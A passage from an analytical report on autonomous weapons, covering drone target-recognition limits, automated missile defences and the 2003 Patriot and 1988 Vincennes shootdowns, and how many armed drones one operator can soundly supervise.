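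Moving targets are also poorly covered. The Ukrainian ministry's September test used a moving vehicle, but a pilot had to mark it first, so the test measured tracking more than recognition.

### Longer range, and the claim about decoys

CSIS gives the most optimistic account of target recognition in combat. Its March 2025 report on Ukraine says that the range at which software recognises targets had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions. A longer range can let a drone lock on before it comes within a jammer's range. But with the same camera, a truck 1 km away fills only about one-eleventh as much of the picture as it does at 300 metres. Better cameras and models can make up for this. A lower threshold for reporting a target can too, but it causes more false alarms, so a recognition range means little without error rates. A person checking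 the alert at 1 km has the same small patch of the picture to look at.

CSIS also says that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. This is plausible up to a point, because software does not tire and may pick up small differences that an exhausted soldier misses. But in the same report, CSIS lists decoys and camouflage among the main problems for target recognition, and says that inflatable tanks and false artillery positions confuse both algorithms and operators. The claim that software counters them, like the report's hit rates, rests largely on interviews, some with companies that sell the software.

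Independent evidence mostly counts against the broad claim that software can see through disguises. The drop that Stein and colleagues measured is the clearest example. The Institute for the Study of War noted that footage of Russia's Lancet drones showed them hitting some artillery and rocket launchers, but did not show them attacking camouflaged targets. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026), camouflage-coloured obstacles made objects harder to recognise both for people and for most transformers, a newer family of image models. Convolutional networks, an older family, did worst with neutral-coloured obstacles. Some software is therefore fooled by different things than people are, which is useful to an army that has both but does not establish the broad claim.

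Disguise does not always work against software. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested a printed pattern intended to hide uncrewed boats from camera detectors. The detectors failed to detect the boat in a minority of pictures and never labelled it as something harmless. The samples were small, with fewer than 40 pictures for each detector.

The claim is most believable for decoys that developers already know about. If soldiers photograph a new inflatable tank and developers add the pictures to the training set, the software may well learn to reject it. CSIS stresses that developers have to keep retraining their models as the enemy adapts. A better sensor can also help. The X10D drone, made by the American firm Skydio, has a thermal camera that lets operators judge whether a vehicle has run recently. This should expose many dummies, but real tanks that have been idle for days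 could be mistaken for dummies too.

### Software against analysts

The best-known comparison of soldiers and software was reported by the Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Project Maven's software did so about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow. Image models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to current software. They also came without false-alarm rates or a figure for soldiers in snow. No newer public comparison of analysts and software on the same military pictures seems to exist.

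Some evidence from outside the military suggests that people and machines make different mistakes. *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection* (2025) describes cases in which a model failed on pictures of camouflaged objects. When the model marked an object where there was only background, people could easily tell that nothing was there. When it missed a real object, people also found the object hard to see. If this holds for drone footage, a person who looks properly and is willing to overrule the machine would be good at catching its false alarms but poor at catching its misses.

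People also make terrible mistakes when they identify targets without software. In April 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A former U.S. Navy fighter pilot turned robotics professor recounts the case in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019). She thought computer vision was then far too unreliable for such decisions, but argued that if software proved better than people in similar circumstances, armies would be obliged to use it. That condition would be hard to meet, because "similar circumstances" would have to include the haste and confusion in which the F-15 pilots made their mistake.

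### Why errors are hard to foresee

Her article describes a vision model that recognised a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in normal positions but failed when they appeared in unusual ones. Such positions, like a bus lying on its side, are more common in war than in ordinary traffic. Engineers could not predict which pictures would cause these errors. Models have improved since 2019, but the results from TNO show that unfamiliar conditions still cause large drops in performance.

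The difficulty comes partly from how developers make these models. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, call a system opaque when people cannot see how it turns an input into an output. Sometimes an expert could work this out in theory, but the model has too many values and connections for anyone to trace. In other cases, nobody knows what the internal patterns mean. Engineers have to test a recognition model to find its mistakes, because it has no line of code they could read, as they could in an ordinary program, to see that it would mistake a bus for a bunker.

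Researchers therefore judge these models by how they behave on a limited set of pictures, and as Alblas and colleagues point out, nobody can test every possible picture. Such tests can still show that one model is better than another on the same pictures, or that a model fails in snow, in which case a commander can refuse to use it in those conditions. Alblas and colleagues are trying to speed up the search for such weaknesses by having a second AI model group the test pictures and describe what each group has in common. On pictures of dogs, the method found faults that the researchers had added deliberately, such as artificial snow. On military pictures, the descriptions overlapped, and the researchers do not think the method can replace human inspection yet.

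Testing is much worse at showing that an error is rare. If software raises no false alarms on 300 independent civilian objects, the test shows with 95 percent confidence only that its false-alarm rate is below about 1 percent. In the earlier example, a rate of 1 percent still made a third of the alerts wrong. Also, 300 frames from a handful of videos do not count as 300 independent objects. The 289 vehicles from Ukraine are in some ways closer to three tests than to 289, because light, camera and season hardly change within a video.

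A large training set can't replace this kind of evidence. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) discuss the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose algorithm reportedly trained on more than 800,000 frames. They calculate that this is less than ten hours of film, and ask whether it is enough for a weapon that kills. They are right to be suspicious of the frame count, but running time isn't a good measure either. The variety of the frames is what matters, because 800,000 well-chosen pictures could cover far more situations than a thousand hours of footage of the same field.

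Ukrainian developers often retrain their target-recognition models because the enemy keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. Each update produces a somewhat different model, so the old test results may no longer apply. Wood and Rebera warn that a model may be replaced before its review is finished. An army can keep using a thoroughly tested model as it goes out of date, or field a newer one it knows less about.

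### What an object is, and whether it may be attacked

All the figures so far concern identifying what an object is. That information is more useful for some classes than for others when a commander is deciding whether to attack.

Machine recognition helps most with tanks. Civilians don't drive them, so correctly recognising an enemy tank gives a commander most of the information needed about the object itself, though not about the people near it. The tank may still be a wreck, or its crew may be trying to surrender. A truck is more ambiguous because armies and farmers use the same models. Propane tanks have a distinctive shape but no particular connection with fighting, and the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia may have recognised its propane tanks correctly.

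A person's shape is almost no help in telling soldiers from civilians, and on a thermal camera a uniform may look no different from a work jacket. Wood and Rebera imagine security software that flags an unarmed man as a threat. An officer looks at the video, sees that he has no weapon, and takes no action. If the same software directed an autonomous weapon, no one would be there to check. Recognising a weapon correctly would not be enough either, because a wounded or surrendering soldier may still have a rifle beside him.

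Labels can hide this difficulty. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company whose recognition kit fits most strike drones, told CSIS that its software can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, among other things. A class for civilian cars lets the software distinguish them from other vehicles, if it classifies them correctly. Shuvo and colleagues used pictures with a class for soldiers but none for civilians, so software trained on them will either label a farmer a soldier or leave him unlabelled.

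## Defensive weapons that fire faster than people can decide

Incoming missiles are easier to tell apart from civilians than soldiers are. Nothing civilian skims the sea towards a warship at twice the speed of sound, whereas a farmer can look like a soldier to a thermal camera. Navies have let machines fire at such missiles for decades, and armies have done the same against rockets and ballistic missiles. When the crew switches these defences to automatic, they are operator-supervised autonomous weapons. They are the strongest case for letting a weapon select its own targets. However, they have also killed airmen on their own side, and the crew of one such system, firing it manually, shot down an airliner full of civilians.

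### From radar echo to shot

Phalanx is a fast-firing gun that many navies mount on their ships as a last defence against missiles. One radar searches for objects coming towards the ship, and a computer compares their speed and course with limits that people set beforehand. If an object falls within those limits, a second radar follows both the object and the stream of shells so that the computer can correct the aim. In the manual setting, Phalanx does everything up to the shot and then waits for an operator to fire. In the automatic setting, it opens fire by itself. C-RAM (for "counter-rocket, artillery and mortar") is the version that protects bases on land. Shells that miss there can fall on land, so anti-aircraft guns often fire shells that destroy themselves in the air.

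Aegis does the same job for a whole ship or group of ships, at much longer range. It links a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles, and can track many objects at once. The crew can control every launch themselves, or enter rules about a target's speed, direction and other features and let the system fire automatically at anything that meets them.

Patriot is the U.S. Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies radar tracks and, according to MIT Technology Review, shows the results to the crew as icons on a screen. Patriot also sends aircraft a coded request to identify themselves as friendly. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode the system will not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.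 In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else to hit. But Patriot works lower down, among airliners and friendly jets. Hawley's main complaint is that once the crew switched the automatic mode on, they had few chances to influence what it did.

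### How much time there is

The time a crew has to decide is roughly

time available = detection range / speed − the system's own delay.

A missile flying at 680 metres per second covers 10 km in 14.7 seconds. The defence needs some of that time for the radar to confirm a track, the gun or launcher to aim, and the shot to reach the target. If this takes five seconds (a figure chosen only for illustration), the crew has less than ten seconds to notice the alert, understand it and act.

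| Incoming object | Seen at | Speed | Time to impact | Left after a five-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast missile | 10 km | 680 m/s | 14.7 s | 9.7 s |
| The same missile, seen late | 5 km | 680 m/s | 7.4 s | 2.4 s |
| Propeller-driven attack drone | 10 km | 50 m/s | 200 s | 195 s |
| Small drone, seen late | 500 m | 28 m/s | 18 s | 13 s |

Halving the range at which the crew sees the missile cuts their time to decide by about three-quarters, because the delay stays the same. Nobody can weigh a decision in 2.4 seconds, so an operator who had to approve that shot would either press the button by reflex, which adds very little judgement, or press it too late.

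Deciding in time is harder when several missiles arrive at once. Hawley is skeptical of Patriot's automation, but he accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm people who try to control each engagement. He also warns that crews may trust the system too little and restrict it when it should be free to act.

The United States adds a humanitarian argument that C-RAM can give commanders time for "a considered response". The quickest way to stop rocket fire is to shell the place the rockets came from, which may be a schoolyard. If guns destroy the rockets in the air, the commander can send a drone to look at the schoolyard first, or wait until the launch crew has driven away from it. This is a good argument, because fast interception gives the commander time to judge how to respond. But the American paper describes no case in which a commander used the time this way, and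 an interception does not oblige anyone to.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) contains the British inquiry's findings.

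The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the screen showed it coming straight at them. With about a minute to decide, they sent the coded signal, got no reply, and fired.

The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a jet descending towards its own airfield fitted them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq had.

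Patriot already counted the lack of a reply among the signs of a hostile missile, so the missing reply added almost nothing to the classification, though it must have looked like confirmation to the Patriot crew. The Tornado's crew did not know that their transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring unit's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry believed they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had had that picture.

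Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft too, since Patriot would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and did not focus on teaching them to spot false alarms.

The American inquiry placed less blame on Patriot than the British one did. U.S. Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors. One was the transponder, and five were Patriot's criteria, rules, training, isolation and identification procedures. The British account is more convincing because transponders fail in every war, and a defence that kills a friendly crew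 whenever one fails is badly set up.

The second shootdown came in April, even though commanders had tried to prevent another by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. This let Patriot stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. Then radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that a battery in automatic mode would then fire at once. The battery fired, and because there was no ballistic missile, the interceptor's seeker searched for a target and found a U.S. Navy F/A-18. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot.

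Two accounts of this case differ, but in both the operators believed what the system showed them. Central Command found that the operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post report preserved in the AI Incident Database. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft. If he is right, "misidentification" is slightly the wrong word, because the crew accepted a missile that did not exist.

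Problems with testing and training, along with the Army's confidence in Patriot, help explain why they believed it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem and crews' training never included the warning. Apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had made the Army confident. The Army's own inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little preparation. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) added that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had declined.

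Even a good system would have struggled, because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000, but they made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements that American Patriot units fought. Rare targets make recognition software unreliable in the same way, and Patriot's false-alarm rate was far lower than that of any camera-based model in the previous section.

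The panel judged eight of the nine other engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. None of the missiles hurt anyone or damaged anything. The panel called the missile defence a substantial success but still recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

That remedy has a drawback. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. By luck, no more missiles came. Hawley also doubts that better supervision is possible. An Army general described the operator's job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley thinks people are bad at that kind of work. When he wrote in 2017, tests of new Patriot software still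 produced incidents like those of 2003.

### What the crew of the Vincennes believed

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, which Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later two of the cruiser's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The captain, not the ship's Aegis combat system, chose the target, and he turned the firing key.

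The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. They differed so much that the investigators called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist.

| | What the ship's equipment recorded | What the crew believed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | Nothing, since Aegis could not identify types | An Iranian F-14 fighter |
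| Transponder | The airliner's code, 6760, throughout; a military code once, briefly, on a separate console | The military code of an F-14 |
| Altitude | A steady climb to about 13,500 feet | A rapid descent in the last half-minute |
| Route | Inside the civilian air corridor, 3 or 4 miles off its centre line | A turn out of the corridor to attack |

The crew first took the aircraft for an F-14 because of a stray signal. An operator had pointed his console at Bandar Abbas to pick up the aircraft's transponder, and the console stayed pointed there after the aircraft had moved away. The military code it picked up plausibly came from another aircraft on the ground. The ship never received the code again, but the operator had announced an F-14, and only one officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner.

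The altitude error is stranger, because a petty officer repeatedly reported, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship while his own console showed it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser had the same figures but passed the report on without looking at them. The doctors suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure an attack has begun rejects whatever does not fit. Captain Rogers was busy with the gunboats and a gun that had stopped working, and the large screens he relied on could not show live altitude, so he went by what his officers told him.

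The investigation does not support some later summaries of the case. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output, and they offer the case as an example of algorithm aversion. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. Aegis therefore gave the crew no identification to reject. They had an accurate altitude and a code of the kind airliners send, though a fighter could send one too, and they misread or ignored both.

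It is less clear how much the mistakes mattered. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought that the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because the unidentified aircraft had come from a partly military airfield, kept approaching and answered no warnings. Both men were judging their own side, and Crowe had initially relied on the crew's account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* describes how he first announced that the plane was diving and outside its corridor.

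The case also shows that the reaction-time formula gives the most time a crew can have, and that a crew in a gunfight may have far less. Vincennes detected the airliner 47 nautical miles (87 km) away, about seven minutes' flight at an airliner's speed. But the captain heard about the aircraft only some four minutes before he decided, and Crist estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

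People deferred to a machine that was wrong in 2003 and misread correct data in 1988, so neither trusting the system nor leaving the decision to a person would have prevented both incidents. On the British account, a person did decide to fire at the Tornado. The 2003 error is an example of automation bias, which psychologists have also studied in controlled experiments. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines Army and Navy air-defence incidents alongside failures of car and aircraft automation.

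A narrower definition of the target might have helped in both cases. Rules that matched only Iraq's missiles would probably have excluded the Tornado. A large aircraft climbing through 12,000 feet at 700 km/h would not have matched the rules of a weapon limited to fast, low missiles, provided that the crew left those rules unchanged.

### Why these defences are easier to justify

The best reason to let these weapons fire without a human decision is the nature of their targets. A rocket or a shell has nobody inside it, cannot surrender, and is never a civilian's property. If the weapon classifies it correctly, the only people at risk are those under the debris and stray shells. The target class is also narrower than "truck" or "armed man", because speed and course distinguish a missile from most other objects without any need to guess at someone's intent.

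It also helps that a crew can switch a gun to automatic when an attack is likely and switch it off when a friendly helicopter is due. The crew knows roughly what else is within a few kilometres, whereas the operators of a drone that searches a distant valley for an hour don't have that knowledge of the valley. The American directive on autonomy exempts some defences of this kind from its strictest review.

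The crew's presence, which people usually cite as another safeguard, offers only limited protection. A crew with 2.4 seconds will not stop the first wrong shot, though they may stop the second. Most of their judgement goes into deciding when the weapon should be on, what it may fire at and who needs to be told. If they do that badly, they can correct little later.

These reasons apply to some defensive weapons more than others. In 2003, Patriot was a defensive weapon with a crew at the controls, but its target class was too broad, its batteries stayed on alert for weeks, and its missiles reached far into airspace full of friendly aircraft. Ships have the same problem when their own aircraft are nearby. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* describes a more recent case in which a U.S. Navy cruiser shot down an American fighter.

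### A cheap drone over a town

If the same kind of gun stands on the edge of a town and the crew sees a propeller-driven drone 10 km away, they have more than three minutes to act. In that time, someone can look at the drone through a camera, call air traffic control and choose when to shoot. Speed therefore doesn't justify letting the gun fire without a human decision when the crew sees a single drone early.

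The time pressure returns when the crew sees the drone late, as in the last row of the table, or when there are many drones. If twenty arrive together, the crew has the same three minutes in total, which is under ten seconds for each drone. Russia attacked Ukrainian cities with drones in such numbers in 2025, and Ukraine met them with a mixture of missiles, jamming, mobile gun crews and small interceptor drones. An interceptor is still semi-autonomous if a pilot marks its target, however well it steers itself in the final approach. An army can therefore automate the hard part of the chase and still leave the choice of target to a person, but it needs a pilot for each interceptor or software that lets one pilot handle several.

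The target class is less clearly defined than it was at sea. Hobbyists, farmers, police forces and news crews all fly small drones, some of them the same models that armies use. Radar may establish that an object is a drone, but not who is flying it or why. In a country at peace, harmless drones will vastly outnumber the rest, a worse form of the Defense Science Board's problem of 4,000 friendly flights to one missile. Shooting down a hobbyist's drone kills nobody in the air, so a mistake does less harm than it did in 2003, unless the weapon mistakes a light aircraft for a drone.

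Over a town, most of the danger is on the ground, because the shells, the interceptor and the wrecked drone, perhaps with a live warhead, fall on streets rather than into the sea. If the drone is heading for a power station beyond the last houses, shooting it down early moves the explosion from the power station to the people living in front of it. If it is heading for a block of flats, waiting could be the worse mistake. A gun set to fire as soon as it can hit would fire early in both cases. Choosing between firing now and letting the drone fly on for 20 seconds requires a judgement about civilian harm, and with one slow drone a person has time to make it.

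Officials in the United States are under pressure to act faster against drones. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a Pentagon memo of 5 November that tells officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The memo follows a surge of unauthorised drones over American bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. It concerns approvals by people, so it is not evidence that software that fires by itself guards American towns. But it does bear on how people there would use their judgement, because officials who have to report every refusal, but not every drone they shot down by mistake, will learn to refuse less often. DefenseScoop, which published Vincent's article, also reported an agreement between federal agencies in November to counter drones without compromising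 civilian safety. Countering drones and keeping civilians safe will sometimes conflict.

When drones attack a town, there is a good case for using software to find them, track them and divide them among the defenders. The case for letting software fire without human approval is much weaker, and depends on the attack being too large for people to handle one drone at a time. Even then, someone who knows the town can decide beforehand which districts the guns may fire over.

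## One operator supervising many weapons

Attack drones, like interceptors, require many operators if a person must choose every target. Supporters argue that autonomy multiplies what one operator can do. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* wanted a single operator, working beside a commander, to direct the whole swarm, rather than "100-250 Soldiers or Marines running around with joysticks in their hands".

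### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can run at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to understand the robot's situation and give it new instructions.

number of machines = neglect time / interaction time + 1

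If a drone can fly acceptably for 100 seconds without attention (its neglect time) and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to five others during those 100 seconds, so one person can run six. If a better autopilot doubles the neglect time to 200 seconds, the number rises to 11. This is the simplest form of the supporters' claim, and it is sound as far as flying goes.

But six is a ceiling, because an operator with six such drones has no spare time, and switching between them also takes time. Olsen and Goodrich think that regaining the context of each robot probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. If the operator needs another 10 seconds to recall where a drone is and what it was doing, interaction time rises to 30 seconds and the limit falls to four. Adding robots makes this worse, because the operator has more to remember and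 search through. Software can point out which robot needs help most, but it can pick the wrong one. Olsen and Goodrich compare it to a security system that shows the guard whichever camera detects the most movement, so that during a windstorm the guard sees waving trees.

The formula also uses averages, but emergencies don't arrive at regular intervals. If a jammer disrupts all six drones at once, the last one waits 100 seconds for help.

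Researchers have tried to improve on these estimates. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured how many robots people actually kept working and calculated the interaction effort from that number. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, report that their new model is more accurate than the usual models based on neglect time.

The number of drones one operator can supervise is likely to vary between swarms. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Adding two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more reduced it. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and software could do this task. The result still matters for an operator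 who suddenly takes over a colleague's drones.

### Why reviewing attacks sets a lower limit

Suppose each drone needs a five-second instruction every five minutes to keep flying. The formula then gives a limit of 295 / 5 + 1 = 60 drones. If each drone also proposes a target every five minutes, and a careful review takes 30 seconds, the limit for the reviews alone is 270 / 30 + 1 = 10.

With 20 drones, a proposal arrives every 15 seconds on average. Each takes 30 seconds to review, so proposals arrive twice as fast as the operator can review them. A better autopilot doesn't help, because the operator spends those 30 seconds looking at the target and its surroundings.

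Even ten drones are too many in practice, because some proposals arrive close together. If they arrive at random and every review takes exactly 30 seconds, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = *u* × review time / (2 × (1 − *u*)),

where *u* is the share of the operator's time that reviews take up. With five drones the wait is 15 seconds, with eight it is a minute, and with nine it is two and a quarter minutes. With ten, the queue keeps growing. An operator with eight drones therefore decides, on average, 90 seconds after the drone proposed the target. A truck travelling at 50 km/h covers 1.25 km in that time. If 20 drones come upon a convoy together and each proposes a different vehicle, the operator needs ten minutes to work through them.

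An army with 20 drones and one overloaded operator has four ways out:

| Change | Example | Share of each reviewer's time | What the army gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer drones | 8 drones, one reviewer | 80 percent | More than half of the search |
| More reviewers | 20 drones, three reviewers | 67 percent | Much of the saving in people |
| Shorter reviews | 12 seconds for each target | 80 percent | Time to look for civilians nearby |
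| Group approval | Five targets in each 30-second review | 40 percent | All but six seconds for each target |

Group approval is reasonable when the targets share their surroundings. One careful look may be enough for five tanks together in an empty field. If the five are scattered across a district, with different people near each, the operator has to check five places. Doing this properly takes 150 seconds, and the operator again has twice as much work as time allows.

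Better recognition software could help more than any of these. In the earlier example of a drone flying over 1,000 objects, the better model found as many targets with 29 alerts instead of 68. The operator would have less than half as many alerts to review and would still decide on every attack. However, software that finds more real targets adds to the operator's work.

The 30 seconds and five minutes are illustrative, and both would vary widely. A drone over an empty steppe may propose nothing all day, while a review in a city could take much longer than 30 seconds.

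### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

The best field evidence comes from OFFSET, a research programme on urban swarms run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which held its final exercise in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Earlier studies had found that people's workload rose with the number of ground robots and that performance often suffered, according to IEEE Spectrum. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm, and concluded that one person can supervise 100 robots of different types.

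The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a tabletop model. He could order the swarm to search a building, and the software would choose suitable vehicles, plan their routes and send them back when their batteries ran low. The team had written plans for much of the mission beforehand, and the commander started them one phase at a time.

How many robots one person controlled depends on how they are counted. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* puts the number at 130. On the main days of the study, the commander had 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus simulated ones that looked the same in the headset. On 16 November, when important visitors came to watch, 74 real vehicles set out in the first 35 minutes. The commander later reached a total of 103 vehicles, at least 12 of them simulated. The largest real swarm, with 140 vehicles in the launch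 area, had two commanders.

Sensors on the commander's body and in the room fed an algorithm that estimated workload every five seconds. The algorithm classed 3.2 percent of its 12,181 estimates as overload. The share was 16 percent while the visitors were watching. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on a day when the radio network kept failing. If weapons had sent the commander a target proposal every 15 seconds, 17 would have arrived in that time.

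The average of 3.2 percent is probably too low, partly because it includes long periods when failures kept most of the real vehicles on the ground. The team also couldn't fit an eye tracker under the headset, so it estimated visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single large drone. This matters because an operator who reviews targets relies mainly on sight. Both commanders had also helped to build the system, so ordinary soldiers might have found the work harder.

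The failures were mostly technical. In gusts of 28 miles per hour (45 km/h), some older drones fell out of the sky. At one point the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, which one commander described as "flying blind".

The same commander felt "red lined" when he could not trust the software to pick vehicles and had to choose them one by one. He could direct so many robots because he rarely had to think about any one of them, but an operator supervising weapons would have to give each attack individual attention to review it carefully.

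The exercise did not test such reviews. Printed tags that the robots' cameras could read easily stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, and the software used a lookup table to identify them. The commander could send robots against a particular tag, but never had to work out whether the person it represented was a fighter. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition could increase the workload. An operator checking real targets would depend on live video, which they had found of little use outdoors in earlier exercises because the pictures were poor and the connection kept dropping.

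Other people helped run the swarm by swapping batteries, watching for danger in the field, running the computer that passed on orders, and telling the commander what to do next. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided its people into five roles, including an operator who directed the swarm and a "health engineer" who watched the network and the condition of individual robots. A swarm run this way can still save a lot of labour, but having one operator does not mean that only one person is involved.

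### Swarms and uncrewed wingmen since 2025

Recent trials have added live warheads, though with far fewer machines. In a test on an American range, one soldier used software from the company Auterion to direct three armed drones, which hit three separate targets at once. According to Kiến Thức's *Auterion thử nghiệm bầy đàn drone Skynode tấn công đa mục tiêu*, the operator designated the targets, and the software handled navigation, formation, collision avoidance and terminal guidance. By that account, a person selected every target, so the drones were semi-autonomous.

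Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026) describes a looser arrangement, in which the operator gave general commands and the software organised the attacks according to set priorities. It also says each drone would continue its task even if it lost all contact with the operator. Either way, the operator had only three targets to think about, and they were on a firing range.

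In an earlier Auterion trial, ten drones found, confirmed, tracked and attacked targets "under human supervision", according to Kiến Thức. The phrase could mean that a person approved each attack or only that someone could have stopped it.

Swarm Aero (2026) says its software let one operator run a whole attack sequence with air and sea drones at a U.S. Navy exercise in Florida in 2026. Its chief executive speaks of one person commanding "dozens" of machines, but the company mentions seven platforms in its listed results. It also reports three hits from three live shots, but a system that hits half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of doing the same. Swarm Aero does not say who approved the shots. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports that the Israeli drone maker Aeronautics also claims to have shown one operator controlling several aircraft,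 but that claim does not cover attacks.

Air forces want fighter pilots to direct larger uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside them, such as Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. Losey (2025) reports in *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* that the company planned to fly the Fury semi-autonomously from the start, to "leapfrog" over parts of the testing. Newdick (2026) reports in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* that it has since flown with F-35s, but that in September 2026 Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of the two aircraft as a team. These flights do not yet show how a pilot would approve the Fury's shots.

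Fan-out is also lower for a fighter pilot, because flying and fighting already take up most of the pilot's attention. A pilot who can spare a quarter of it could supervise one and a half machines, rather than the six in the first example.

In a test in Sweden in January 2026, a drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it without anyone approving the strike. People had set the limits of the mission and pressed the start button, and a pilot on standby never stepped in, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. The test involved a single drone, which a standby pilot can watch closely, but one pilot can't watch 20 drones that way.

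One person can direct the movement and search of dozens of vehicles, given good software, operator training and a support crew. No public test has checked whether one person can soundly judge many attacks. A proper test would mix military targets with civilians and doubtful cases, then count how many wrong attack proposals the operator let through as the number of vehicles grew.

### Stopping attacks instead of approving them

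An army can avoid the queue by letting the weapons attack unless the operator objects, which makes them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. But the operator still has to look at each target to decide whether to object, and this takes just as long as deciding whether to approve. When the operator falls behind, the weapons attack targets without review, whereas they would leave those targets alone if they needed approval. With 20 drones and 30-second reviews, at least half of the attacks would go ahead without review.

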